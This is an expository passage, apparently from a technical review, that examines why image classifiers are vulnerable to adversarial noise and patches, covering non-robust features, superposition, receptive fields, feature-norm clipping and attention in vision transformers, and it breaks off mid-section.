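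| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked pictures, random wrong class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked pictures, wrong class set by the correct one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into a few broad ones. On CIFAR-10, guessing would give 10% accuracy. So the noise that makes one network classify an image as a cat contains something that helps another network recognise real cats, which random quirks of the attacked network could not do.

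Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, a training set with as few brittle patterns as possible. For each training picture $x$, they altered an unrelated picture until it produced nearly the same last-layer activations as $x$ in an adversarially trained network, then gave it the label of $x$. Networks trained normally on this set gained some resistance to noise. The resistance almost disappeared when the activations came from an ordinary network instead. They concluded that vulnerability comes at least partly from the data, not just the training method. They also attributed transfer to shared brittle patterns.

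### Objections to the experiment

The visible content may have helped after all. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that the noise also carries faint traces of robust features, which account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the version with random labels. This leaves most of the accuracy unexplained. These traces also matter less in the harder version, where the original picture's robust features are tied to the wrong label.

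In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered pictures whose labels were all wrong, and it also did well on the normal test set. Wallace treats the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues as one case of learning from errors. Wrong labels can be informative because a dog that a model mistakes for a cat probably looks somewhat like a cat. With random target classes, however, the label has no connection to the original picture, so the information must come through the noise. Wallace's result still casts doubt on where that information originates, because the noise comes from a trained network and may pass on much of what that network has learned, not just isolated patterns in the data.

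Some noise that fools a classifier contains no such information. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial pictures that exploit flaws in one particular classifier. These pictures do not transfer to other classifiers, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify real pictures. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, because they claim that brittle patterns are one cause of vulnerability and their results do not exclude others.

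Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common bugs and non-robust features are among adversarial pictures. For each CIFAR-10 network they attacked, they trained four copies from different random starts and measured how much the noise changed the copies' average output. If the output hardly changed, they counted the picture as a bug of the attacked network. Weak noise produced many bugs. Beyond a certain strength, most successful pictures also changed the copies' output, which they take as a sign of non-robust features.

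This method makes transfer part of the definition, so the counts cannot also be evidence that non-robust features cause transfer. A separate test by Crawford and colleagues supports the distinction better. They applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to attacked pictures. Of the pictures attacked with ordinary PGD, 95% kept the attacker's class. Of those attacked with noise built specifically not to transfer, only 4% kept it, and 86% returned to the correct label.

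They also repeated the experiment with the cleaned-up training set. Ordinary training on it gave 2.0% accuracy against noise of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Their measurements suggest that the set still contains non-robust features, so it is weaker evidence than it seemed in 2019 that changing the data alone can make a network robust.

Another objection is to the word "feature". In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features help networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture or removing noise from it. They found that non-robust features were of little use to these networks, while robust features remained useful, and concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This is consistent with the original experiment, in which both networks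 learned from labels, but it supports a narrower claim, that the patterns help networks that learn to assign labels and may not be general properties of the objects in the pictures.

### Features that share directions

Another explanation places the weakness in superposition, the overlap of feature directions in a layer that stores more features than it has dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues describe the consequence with a formula for reading a feature back out. If $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$ and every $v_i$ has length 1, projecting $h$ onto the direction of feature $j$ gives

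$$v_j^\top h = a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The first term is the true strength of feature $j$. The sum is interference, the false signal that other active features add through their overlap with $v_j$.

In an ordinary picture, few features are active at once and their overlaps have mixed signs, so the interference stays small. An attacker can choose which features to activate so that their small contributions add up, as small pixel changes do. Suppose 50 features each overlap with $v_j$ by 0.04, the typical overlap of random directions in 512 dimensions, and each is active at strength 0.5. With random signs, they add about 0.14 to the reading. If the attacker picks the signs so that all the contributions agree, they add 1.0, as much as a strongly active feature would.

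To test the idea, Stevinson and colleagues built a toy task in which they know every feature. Each input contains some numbers for each of $k$ classes, and the correct label is the class whose numbers have the largest sum. An encoder matrix $W_e$ compresses the input $x$ into a vector $h=W_ex$ with fewer than $k$ dimensions. The score for class $c$ is $z_c=w_c^\top h$, where $w_c$ is that class's vector. The networks reach more than 95% accuracy. Because the label follows from a simple sum, one can recompute it after an attack to check that the network's prediction has changed but the input's true class has not.

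A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score of the target class $t$ relative to the source class $s$ by $(w_t-w_s)^\top W_e\,\delta$. For a fixed Euclidean length, this is largest when $\delta$ points in the direction

$$\delta\propto W_e^\top(w_t-w_s)$$

The noise changes each input in proportion to how far its encoder direction points along the difference between the two class vectors. In the toy networks, the encoder directions for a class nearly coincide with its class vector.

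An example with five classes in two dimensions shows the effect. Each class has one input and one vector of length 1, with the vectors spaced 72 degrees apart. The same vectors are used for encoding and reading out. The goal of the attack is to move an input from class 1 to class 2.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of the class vector | 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
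| Best direction of change, $v_i^\top(w_2-w_1)$ | −0.69 | +0.69 | +1.12 | 0 | −1.12 |
| Clean input | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Input at which classes 1 and 2 tie | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |

The attack changes the inputs of classes 3 and 5 the most, although neither is the source or the target. The difference $w_2-w_1$ points at 126 degrees, which is 18 degrees from the vector of class 3 and 54 degrees from the vector of class 2. Raising the input of class 3 therefore moves $h$ towards class 2 more efficiently than raising the input of class 2. The vector of class 5 points almost opposite to $w_2-w_1$, so the attack lowers the input of class 5.

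On the clean input, class 1 leads class 2 by 1.25 points. When the attack brings the two classes to a tie, class 1 still has by far the largest input, 0.75, so class 1 is still the correct label. Any further step in the same direction changes the network's output to class 2. The attack also changes the inputs of classes 3 and 5, which would look like meaningless noise to someone who knows only the class names. If the five vectors were at right angles, which would need five dimensions, the best attack would change only the inputs of classes 1 and 2. Those inputs would tie at 0.5 each, where the correct label also changes, so an attacker could not change the network's output without making the new output correct.

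PGD attacks on the toy networks closely follow the formula. The average cosine between the perturbations and the predicted direction was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0.00 for random directions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A close match was nearly certain because PGD follows gradients, and in a linear network $W_e^\top(w_t-w_s)$ is exactly the gradient of the score difference. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, still reached a cosine of 0.55 in the largest of these networks.

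Stronger evidence is that attacks succeeded more often as superposition increased. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. In two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 75.8% with four, 31.0% with six and 11.1% with eight. Accuracy also fell in five-dimensional networks, but more slowly. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class vector to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs. In this setting, then, superposition is enough to create adversarial examples.

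The toy networks also offer an explanation of transfer. Rotating all the encoder and class vectors together leaves the best attack unchanged, because it depends only on the angles between them. Two networks that arrange their features at the same angles therefore have the same weaknesses. Stevinson and colleagues controlled the arrangement through the training data:

- When the inputs were independent, networks from different random starts arranged the classes in different orders around the plane, and attacks transferred 5% of the time.
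- When inputs were active in pairs, the paired classes settled at right angles while the rest of the arrangement stayed free. Transfer rose to 33%.
- When each class was often active together with its neighbours in a fixed circular order, nearly all networks found the same arrangement, and transfer reached 98%.

### Interference in image classifiers

Nobody has a full list of the features in a real classifier, but the class vectors are known. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow bottleneck layer added just before the class scores. Narrowing this layer forces the class vectors closer together. For each successful attack, they compared a gradient-based estimate of how much the noise raises or lowers each class score with $w_c^\top(w_t-w_s)$, which they calculated from the weights alone. They left out the source and target classes because an attack must change those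 scores to succeed.

On CIFAR-10, the correlation fell from 0.89 with a 2-dimensional bottleneck to 0.81 with 3 dimensions, 0.59 with 5 and 0.16 with 10. In one example, noise that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the class vectors. On CIFAR-100, the correlation fell from 0.61 at 20 dimensions to 0.34 at 100. A narrow bottleneck makes the transformers less accurate, but the correlation for ResNet-50 fell similarly, from 0.80 to 0.33, while its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images stayed between 94% and 98%.

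The correlation is higher at 2 dimensions partly because an attack has to move $h$ at least somewhat along $w_t-w_s$, and a plane has only one other dimension in which $h$ can move. The lower correlations for wider bottlenecks are better evidence about ordinary networks.

Ordinary classifiers have no such bottleneck, but their activations may still use only a few dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers with 384-dimensional tokens and varied the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. As they increased it, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

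These correlations describe the form of the noise but do not show that interference makes it succeed. Across the CIFAR-10 transformers, average overlap between class vectors fell from 0.61 to 0.12 as the bottleneck widened from 2 to 10 dimensions. Accuracy under noise of 2/255 barely changed, from 11.5% for the narrowest network to 13.8% for the widest, even though accuracy on clean pictures rose from 58% to 89%. Stevinson and colleagues reasonably cite this result as evidence that low capacity does not explain the vulnerability. It is equally good evidence against superposition in the last layer as the main cause, since reducing the overlap between classes should then have made the wider networks more resistant. Superposition in earlier layers, which the bottleneck does not control, could still be responsible.

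The explanation of transfer is also less certain for image classifiers. The 98% comes from the toy networks. Stevinson and colleagues show that transformers trained from different random starts arrange their class vectors similarly, with "cat" near "dog", for instance. But when they fine-tuned a transformer pretrained on millions of ImageNet pictures, it made almost no mistakes on CIFAR-10, and the order of its class vectors varied at random from run to run. If shared arrangements of the classes were the main cause of transfer, attacks should transfer poorly between such networks.

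In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether changing superposition changes a network's vulnerability, and the reverse. Their toy network is trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. It stores more features when each one is rarer in the data, because rare features seldom occur together. Across 30 networks, vulnerability rose with the amount of superposition, except for a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training lowered both. In the networks they compared in detail, it halved the average overlap between features. Many of the adversarially trained networks were more robust than their superposition alone would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

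Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to study ResNet-18 on ImageNet. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and these directions serve as estimates of the features. Accurate reconstruction should be harder in layers with more superposition. The autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately for adversarially trained ResNet-18s that were more robust, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign that these networks had less superposition. But the result fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues equally well, because a network that has learned to ignore brittle patterns has fewer features to store, which would also make its activations easier to reconstruct.

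They also counted how many dictionary features each picture activates:

| Stage of ResNet-18 | Clean pictures | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filters | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

Under PGD, the number of active features rises modestly at first, then jumps to 2.8 times the clean level in the last stage. This pattern would be expected if interference at each layer activates more features in the next, and it resembles the uneven growth Yun and colleagues measured. But FGSM, a weaker attack, leaves the number in the last stage almost unchanged. The dictionaries were also learned from ordinary images, so some of the extra features under PGD may appear only because the autoencoder represents unfamiliar activations poorly.

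Brittle patterns in the data and interference between features can both explain a classifier's vulnerability. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the brittleness to the data, so any network that learns the pattern should inherit it. According to Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature can be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the class, and brittle in one that does not. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the superposition throughout a real classifier without changing its data. Gorton and Lewis say that no method for this exists, so they could show only that adversarial training changes superposition in ResNet-18, not that superposition causes its vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary, and they expect its importance to vary with the attack and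 the model.

Neither paper tested patches. The formula for the best perturbation assumes a limit on the Euclidean length of the whole change. A real patch has no such limit, and its changes are too large for the linear approximation. If a patch did have such a limit, the same algebra would keep the entries of $W_e^\top(w_t-w_s)$ inside the mask and set the rest to zero.

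## How a patch works in a convolutional network

Full-image noise can directly change every position of a feature map, whereas a patch changes one small region and its effect spreads only as far as the filters reach. The network averages the last feature map over all positions equally, so a patch has to outweigh many positions that it barely affects. According to the leading explanation, it does this by making the few vectors near it very long.

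### Why the influence stays local

A 3 by 3 filter combines a pixel only with its immediate neighbours. In an example from *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021), one position after three such layers depends on a 7 by 7 square of pixels, called the theoretical receptive field. Pixels near the centre of this square count more than those at the edge, because more routes through the network connect them to the output. Along a row of seven pixels, the numbers of routes are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. In two dimensions these multiply, so the central pixel has 49 routes and a corner pixel has one. The central 3 by 3 square accounts for about half of all 729 routes.

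As layers are added, the counts approach a bell curve, or Gaussian, as Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved. For $n$ layers of $k$ by $k$ filters with equal weights, its standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

Increasing the depth from 3 to 48 layers of 3 by 3 filters widens the theoretical receptive field from 7 to 97 pixels, but $\sigma$ grows only from 1.4 to 5.7.

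The proof assumes a linear network with either the same weights in every layer or random weights with the same variance. Trained networks satisfy neither condition, so the measurements matter more. Luo and colleagues measured influence as the gradient of the output at one position with respect to each input pixel. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the theoretical receptive field was 74 pixels wide, but the effective field did not fill the 32-pixel-wide image. In a network that labels street scenes, the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, but the effective field was about 100 before training and 150 after. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025), a paper on medical image reconstruction, still relies on this account.

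*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) reports that ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, has a theoretical receptive field of 483 by 483 pixels. This is more than twice the picture's width, so a patch anywhere can in principle affect most or all of the last map. But *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found that the effective field's radius is 71 pixels. Positions in the 7 by 7 map are 32 pixels apart, so most of a patch's influence falls within two or three positions of it.

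### Why a few vectors have to be long

Suppose that each of the 49 positions holds a vector of length 1 pointing in the "banana" direction, and that the "toaster" direction is perpendicular to it. A patch replaces the vectors at 9 positions with toaster vectors of length $L$. The banana total is then 40 and the toaster total is $9L$, so the network classifies the image as a toaster only if $L$ exceeds 40/9, or about 4.4. If the patch covered 4 positions, $L$ would have to exceed 11.25, and if it covered 25, $L$ would have to exceed 0.96.

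Noise that reaches all 49 positions can add a toaster component to each banana vector. The total for "banana" is then 49, and the total for "toaster" is 49 times the length of the added component. That length needs to be only slightly more than 1 for the toaster total to be larger, so no position has to stand out from the others.

Yu and colleagues make the same argument for a real network. Let $f_{ij}$ be the clean vector at position $(i,j)$ and $\Delta f_{ij}$ the change caused by the patch. Leaving out the constants, the score of class $c$ is

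$$s_c=\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} w_c^\top\big(f_{ij}+\Delta f_{ij}\big)$$

The target class $t$ beats the correct class $y$ when

$$\sum_{i,j}\Delta f_{ij}^\top(w_t-w_y)\;>\;\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}^\top(w_y-w_t)$$

The left side is the evidence added by the patch, and the right side is the lead that it has to overcome. Yu and colleagues then simplify:

1. The clean picture contains no evidence for the target class, so $f_{ij}^\top w_t$ is zero.
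2. The two class vectors are at right angles and, in the simplest case, equally long.
3. Every clean vector points exactly along $w_y$.
4. Every change points in the most effective direction, along $w_t-w_y$, where its cosine with $w_t$ minus its cosine with $w_y$ is $\sqrt2$.

The condition becomes $\sqrt2\sum\|\Delta f_{ij}\|>\sum\|f_{ij}\|$, so the average change must be at least 0.71 times as long as the average clean vector. The last step uses the effective receptive field. If $e_{ij}$ is the amount of influence that the patch has on position $(i,j)$, then the lengths of the changes are proportional to $e_{ij}$, and

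$$R=\frac{\max\|\Delta f_{ij}\|}{\mathrm{mean}\,\|f_{ij}\|}\;>\;\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\max e_{ij}}{\mathrm{mean}\ e_{ij}}$$

The largest change has to be longer when the influence is more concentrated. For a patch covering 5% of the image and the measured radius of 71 pixels, the formula gives $R>2.2$.

The patch's small area is the only one of the usual differences between patches and noise that is used in this calculation. Unrestricted pixel values also matter, because they make it easier to produce vectors that long.

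### What the measurements show

Yu and colleagues placed such patches at random positions on ImageNet pictures and measured $R$ at the end of each of ResNet-50's four stages:

| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (last map) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average $R$ | 1.05 | 1.80 | 2.98 | 3.39 |

At the end of the first stage, the change at the patch is about as long as a typical clean vector, and by the last stage it is more than three times as long. The change also fades with distance from the patch, roughly following a Gaussian, which supports the use of effective receptive fields here.

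In the last map, $R$ exceeded the estimate of 2.2 for 99.2% of the pictures. This is a weak test, since any smaller estimate would also have passed. The estimate is also not a strict lower bound, because the ideal cosines it assumes have opposite effects on the required $R$. Perfect changes lower it, but clean vectors that all point at the correct class raise it. In a real picture, many positions show background and add little to the correct class. If the clean cosine were 0.5 and the changes were still perfect, $R$ would have to exceed only 1.1. If the cosine difference for the changes were also 0.5, $R$ would have to exceed 3.1.

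The other assumptions matter to different degrees. Yu and colleagues calculate the change by following a straight line from the clean picture to the attacked one, and this step is exact. They then approximate the average gradient on that line with the effective receptive field, which is averaged over ordinary pictures rather than pictures with a half-faded patch. Treating the class vectors as perpendicular is a reasonable approximation in ResNet-50, whose last vectors have 2,048 entries for 1,000 classes. A cosine of 0.2 between the two class vectors would lower the required $R$ by only about 11%, because the clean picture would then already contain some evidence for the target.

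The argument depends on average pooling, but the printed sticker of Brown and colleagues also fooled VGG16, an older convolutional network without it. VGG16 instead feeds the vectors into a layer with separate weights for each position, so a patch could gain influence from the weights at its position as well as from a long vector. Vision transformers replace the fixed average with attention.

Xiang and colleagues also found long vectors, using a different method. They applied ResNet-50's class weights to each position separately, which gives every position its own prediction. A patch covering 3% of the picture raised the share of wrong local predictions on ImageNet from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the network as a whole then misclassified 99.9% of pictures. It failed almost every time because some positions gave the wrong class extremely high scores. The number of wrong positions would not explain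 this, since the increase of 24.5 points corresponds to only 12 of the 49 positions.

### Shortening the vectors

If long vectors are the cause of the error and not just a by-product, shortening them should restore the correct label. Yu and colleagues tested this with feature norm clipping. After each block, the network compares every vector with the average length in its map and shortens those that are too long, without changing their direction:

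$$g_{ij}=\frac{f_{ij}}{\|f_{ij}\|}\,\min\big(\|f_{ij}\|,\ \alpha\cdot\mathrm{mean}\,\|f\|\big)$$

They computed new patches against the clipped networks, with full knowledge of the clipping. For patches made by the method of Brown and colleagues, and $\alpha=1.1$, the accuracies were:

| Network | Clean, ordinary | Clean, clipped | Patched, ordinary | Patched, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 73.3% | 0.3% | 59.6% |
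| Inception-V3 | 77.9% | 74.3% | 0.4% | 59.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 71.6% | 65.5% | 4.7% | 49.5% |

Clipping only slightly reduces accuracy on clean pictures but undoes most of the attack, which is strong evidence that long vectors cause much of the patch's effect. On ResNet-50, accuracy varied only modestly with the target class, from 55.7% to 63.3% across four targets.

However, clipping also shrinks the gradients that pass through the shortened vectors. The attacker uses these gradients to search for a patch, so working patches may exist that the search failed to find.

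The protection was weaker against two kinds of patch. Stretching the patch to four times as wide as it is high lowered accuracy from 58.3% to 55.4%, as expected if the influence spreads over more positions. Using patches made for a single picture lowered it to 50.6%. The derivation assumes that a patch causes nearly the same change in every picture, which may not be true of patches made for only one. Yu and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why clipping still helps against these patches.

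### Larger patches and adaptive attacks

The small banana example suggests that clipping loses most of its protection once the patch is large enough, because the cap depends on the average vector length and the patch's own vectors raise that average. With 9 positions and a single clip at $\alpha=1$, toaster vectors would have to be about 20 times as long as the clean ones, instead of 4.4 times. A patch 1.5 times as wide would control about 20 positions, and its vectors would have to be only 2.1 times as long with clipping, compared with 1.5 times without it. Clipping after every block is stricter than a single clip because it also stops the vectors from growing gradually.

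Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found such a failure in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*. They tested clipping in Faster R-CNN, an object detector (a network that draws a labelled box around each object), using patches that hide people. They measured how well the detector found people by its average precision, a score from 0 to 100%. At the usual patch size, the score was 37.3% without clipping and at least 53% with it, even for patches computed against the clipped detector. When patches computed against the clipped detector were 1.5 times as wide, clipping made no significant difference. Patches computed against the ordinary detector still left the clipped one with a score of more than 60%.

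Clothes covered in an adversarial pattern were even more effective. In simulated scenes, a pattern computed against the clipped detector reduced average precision to 0.91%, compared with 89.05% for a random pattern. A detector does not average its whole feature map into one vector, so the arithmetic does not apply exactly. But these attacks succeed even though no vector can be much longer than the average, so an attack that covers enough of the object does not need unusually long vectors.

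Smaller patches seem to need strong activations more than larger ones do. The defence Zmask searches for unusually strong activations, and an attacker can try to evade it by keeping activations low. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that this also weakens the patch. It reports that evading Jedi, a defence that looks for regions of the picture with unusually high randomness, weakens the patch too.

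### Strong responses from the first layer

A patch changes where the strongest activations fall in the first layer of ResNet-50, despite the norm ratio of 1.05. In *ScaleCert*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2021) summed that layer's activations at each position and marked the 200 strongest of the 12,544 positions. The marked positions formed a single cluster in about 75% of pictures with a patch, whereas they formed more than three clusters in more than 75% of clean pictures.

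When Han and colleagues removed the strongly activated region, the correct prediction usually returned, while predictions for clean pictures rarely changed. Deleting the patch should have this effect anyway, so the experiment shows where the activations are but not that their strength matters. The clustering has a similar weakness, because any small, high-contrast region might activate the first filters strongly.

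A better test added a penalty for first-layer activation to the patch's loss. As the penalty grew, the attack's success rate fell to 7.9%, while a detector based on the strongest positions still recognised 82.1% of cases correctly. Han and colleagues conclude that a patch needs strong activations from the start, because its effect would otherwise fade as it passes through the network. Their result shows that, for this attack on ResNet-50, fooling the classifier conflicts with keeping first-layer activation low. But a heavily weighted penalty can also steer the search away from patches that would do both.

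The conclusion is harder to apply to Dutta and Zhang's nearly invisible patches, because their first-layer activations probably stand out less. But these patches are fairly large and each works on only one image, both of which should reduce the need for strong activations.

### Networks that see only small regions

Another way to test the theory is to limit how many positions a patch can reach. BagNet is a version of ResNet-50 that replaces many 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, which do not combine neighbouring positions. Its variants have theoretical receptive fields of only 9, 17 or 33 pixels. Xiang and colleagues calculate the width of the region that a patch can affect, in positions of the last map, as

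$$\left\lceil \frac{p+r-1}{s}\right\rceil$$

where $p$ is the width of the patch, $r$ the width of the receptive field, $s$ the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions, and the brackets mean rounding up. A patch on 1% of the picture is about 23 pixels wide. In BagNet-17, where $r=17$ and $s=8$, it can reach 5 by 5 positions out of 26 by 26, or 3.7% of the map. In ResNet-50, with $r=483$ and $s=32$, the formula gives 16 positions, which is more than the entire width of the map.

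Even with a small receptive field, a patch can decide BagNet's result if the few vectors it controls are long enough, because BagNet averages its positions. Protection also requires limiting each position's influence, which the Clipped BagNet defence does by squeezing every local class score into the range from −1 to 1. If a patch reaches $k$ positions, together they can favour a wrong class over the correct one by at most $2k$. A picture is safe if the correct class leads by more than $2k$ in total across the positions the patch does not reach.

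*PatchGuard* does this more effectively. For each class, it finds the window of positions with the most evidence, deletes that window and adds up the rest. If an attacker creates very high scores in one place, *PatchGuard* deletes them, and lower scores are not enough to change the result. Like the clipping bound, this guarantees that for some pictures, no patch up to a given size can change the correct answer. The table shows how many ImageNet pictures have that guarantee.

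| Patch size | Clipped BagNet | *PatchGuard* with BagNet-17 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of pixels | 13.4% | 32.3% |
| 2% of pixels | 7.1% | 26.0% |
| 3% of pixels | 3.1% | 19.7% |

These percentages are low, but for the guaranteed pictures, limiting both the number of positions and their scores provably stops every patch of that size. Feature norm clipping has no such guarantee, because the attack used to test it may have missed a patch that works. The drawback is lower accuracy, since even before any defence was added, BagNet classified 56.5% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 76.1% for ResNet-50.

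Xiang and colleagues also limited local class scores to between 0 and 5 on clean pictures from ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 99.0%, so its performance on ordinary pictures hardly depends on high local scores. BagNet-9's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 73.8%. Few of its positions cover enough of the picture to identify the object, and those that do must have high scores to outweigh the rest, so high local scores can also occur without an attack.

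### A patch on 2% of the pixels

The theory predicts that a smaller patch needs longer vectors. Karmon and colleagues attacked Inception-V3 with a square patch of 42 by 42 pixels on pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, about 2% of the area. They placed it near the corners to avoid covering the main object. They optimized the patch to raise the score of the target class and lower the score of whichever class currently ranked first.

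They tried two kinds of pixel values. One kind stayed within the valid brightness range. The other could go beyond it, which no printed patch or ordinary image file can do, and which they compare to shining a bright flashlight into someone's eye. For each of 14 target classes, they made a universal patch of each kind and placed it in the bottom right corner of 100 new pictures:

| Result | Valid pixel values | Unlimited pixel values |
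|---|---|---|
| Target class with at least 90% confidence | 28.3% | 43% |
| Target class ranked first | 74.1% | 89% |
| Original class no longer ranked first | 78.9% | 100% |

Patches made for a single picture and a fixed position, with no limit on their pixel values, did better on the strictest measure, making the network 90% confident in the target class in 79% of attempts.

Success also depended on the target class. Patches for "baseball" gave that class an average confidence above 90% on most kinds of picture, while patches for "volcano" rarely reached 40%. Karmon and colleagues suggest that classes with a recognisable local texture are easier targets than classes defined by their overall shape. This fits the evidence on receptive fields, since a baseball's stitching fits into a few dozen pixels but a volcano's outline does not.

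### Why gradients may miss the patch

Brown and colleagues had described their patch as extremely salient to the network, meaning that it produced more of the network's response than real objects do. To test this, Karmon and colleagues repaired attacked pictures with gradient steps that could change any pixel, continuing until the predicted class changed. One version raised the score of the original class, and the other lowered the score of the target class. They then added up the size of the changes at each pixel and looked for the 42 by 42 window with the largest total.

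If the patch were the most salient region, this window should usually overlap it. When windows were ranked by their largest single change, the top one overlapped the patch in only 0.4% to 0.7% of cases. When they were ranked by total change, it did so in under 0.2% of cases for patches with unlimited values and just over 5% for patches with valid values. A window placed at random would overlap a patch in the corner 2.7% of the time, so all of these results are below chance except the last, which is about twice chance. In one example, where the network classified a sports car as an iPod, the repair mostly changed the front of the car and hardly changed the patch.

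This seems to contradict the evidence for long vectors, but a gradient measures the effect of a small further change, while a vector's contribution depends on what is already there. In a network with average pooling, the gradient of the score $s_c$ at each position of the last map is

$$\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial f_{ij}}=\frac{w_c}{49}$$

The gradient is the same at every position. A vector of length 10 and a vector of length 1 that point in the same direction have identical gradients, although the first contributes ten times as much to the score. The gradient at this layer therefore cannot be used to detect the patch.

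Gradients with respect to the pixels vary across the picture, and they can be small inside a patch because of how the attacker makes it. The attack adjusts the patch's pixels to raise the target score, and near a maximum, small further changes have little effect. For example, if a pixel value $x$ adds $9-(x-3)^2$ to the score, it adds 9 points at $x=3$, where its gradient is zero. This explains the small gradients only partly, because Karmon and colleagues stopped once the patch was reliable enough, not when it was the best possible. For repairs that raise the original class's score, a simpler reason is that the object is still visible outside the patch, so strengthening its features there is easier than drawing a new object inside the patch.

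A method that includes the activations should therefore find the patch more often. Grad-CAM, a common way to show which regions led to a prediction, averages the gradient over all positions for each channel, multiplies each activation by its channel's average, and adds up the channels at each position. With average pooling directly before the class scores, each sum equals the position's contribution to the class score, except that Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, ordinary targeted patches covered about 8% of the picture and received 76% of the Grad-CAM heat, which supports Brown and colleagues' claim about salience.

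But the same paper shows that an attacker can hide the patch from Grad-CAM. When the loss penalised heat at the patch, the patch's share of the heat fell to 6.8%, less than if the heat were spread evenly. The network still gave the target class for 77.9% of pictures, compared with nearly 100% for ordinary patches. This network, VGG19, has separate weights for each position after its last feature map. Averaging the gradients discards those differences, so for this network Grad-CAM doesn't give the exact contribution of each position. A patch could have strong activations that matter at its own position but receive little weight in the average. The result therefore shows that Grad-CAM can miss the cause of an error, but it doesn't show that the patch worked with weak activations.

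In about 70% of Dutta and Zhang's attacked pictures, the region Grad-CAM highlighted most strongly did not overlap the patch, even though the patches were not trained to evade Grad-CAM. Patches fitted to one picture may work partly by strengthening evidence already present elsewhere in it, in which case no single feature vector would have a large norm. Measuring feature norms for these patches would show whether this is the case.

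## How a patch works in a vision transformer

In a vision transformer, unlike a convolutional network, a patch can reach every token in the first layer. It can also raise its own weight in the averages that other tokens compute. Experiments show that capturing attention this way makes a patch much more powerful, but some patches succeed without it. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), a paper on a patch defence, calls this capture "attention hijack" and presents it as the way patches fool transformers, which is a broader claim than the experiments support.

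### What one token can do in one layer

Suppose a patch exactly covers one of the 196 squares of a picture, so that it controls one token, $p$. In the first layer, the output of an attention head for any other token $i$ is

$$o_i = a_{ip}\,v_p + (1-a_{ip})\,r_i,\qquad a_{ip}=\frac{e^{s_{ip}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}},\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{D_h}}$$

where $r_i$ is the weighted average of the values of all the other tokens. The patch cannot change $r_i$ in this layer. It can change $v_p$ through its value vector and $a_{ip}$ through its key. If it changes the weight from $a$ to $a'$ and the value from $v$ to $v'$, the output moves by

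$$\Delta o_i = a'(v'-r_i)-a(v-r_i)$$

If all 197 tokens have equal scores, each has a weight of about 0.5%. If the patch's score is 5.3 points above the others, its weight is 50%, and at 10 points above, it is 99%. At a weight of 0.5%, the patch's value vector would have to be almost 200 times as long as $r_i$ to contribute as much as the rest of the picture. At 99%, a value vector of normal length replaces nearly everything else. The weight matters because a vision transformer rescales each token before attention, which limits how long a value vector can get.

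In a single attention layer, the patch can influence all tokens at once, including the class token, which is the only one used to compute the class scores. A 3 by 3 convolutional filter would spread the patch's influence only one position further per layer.

### Moving a key towards the queries

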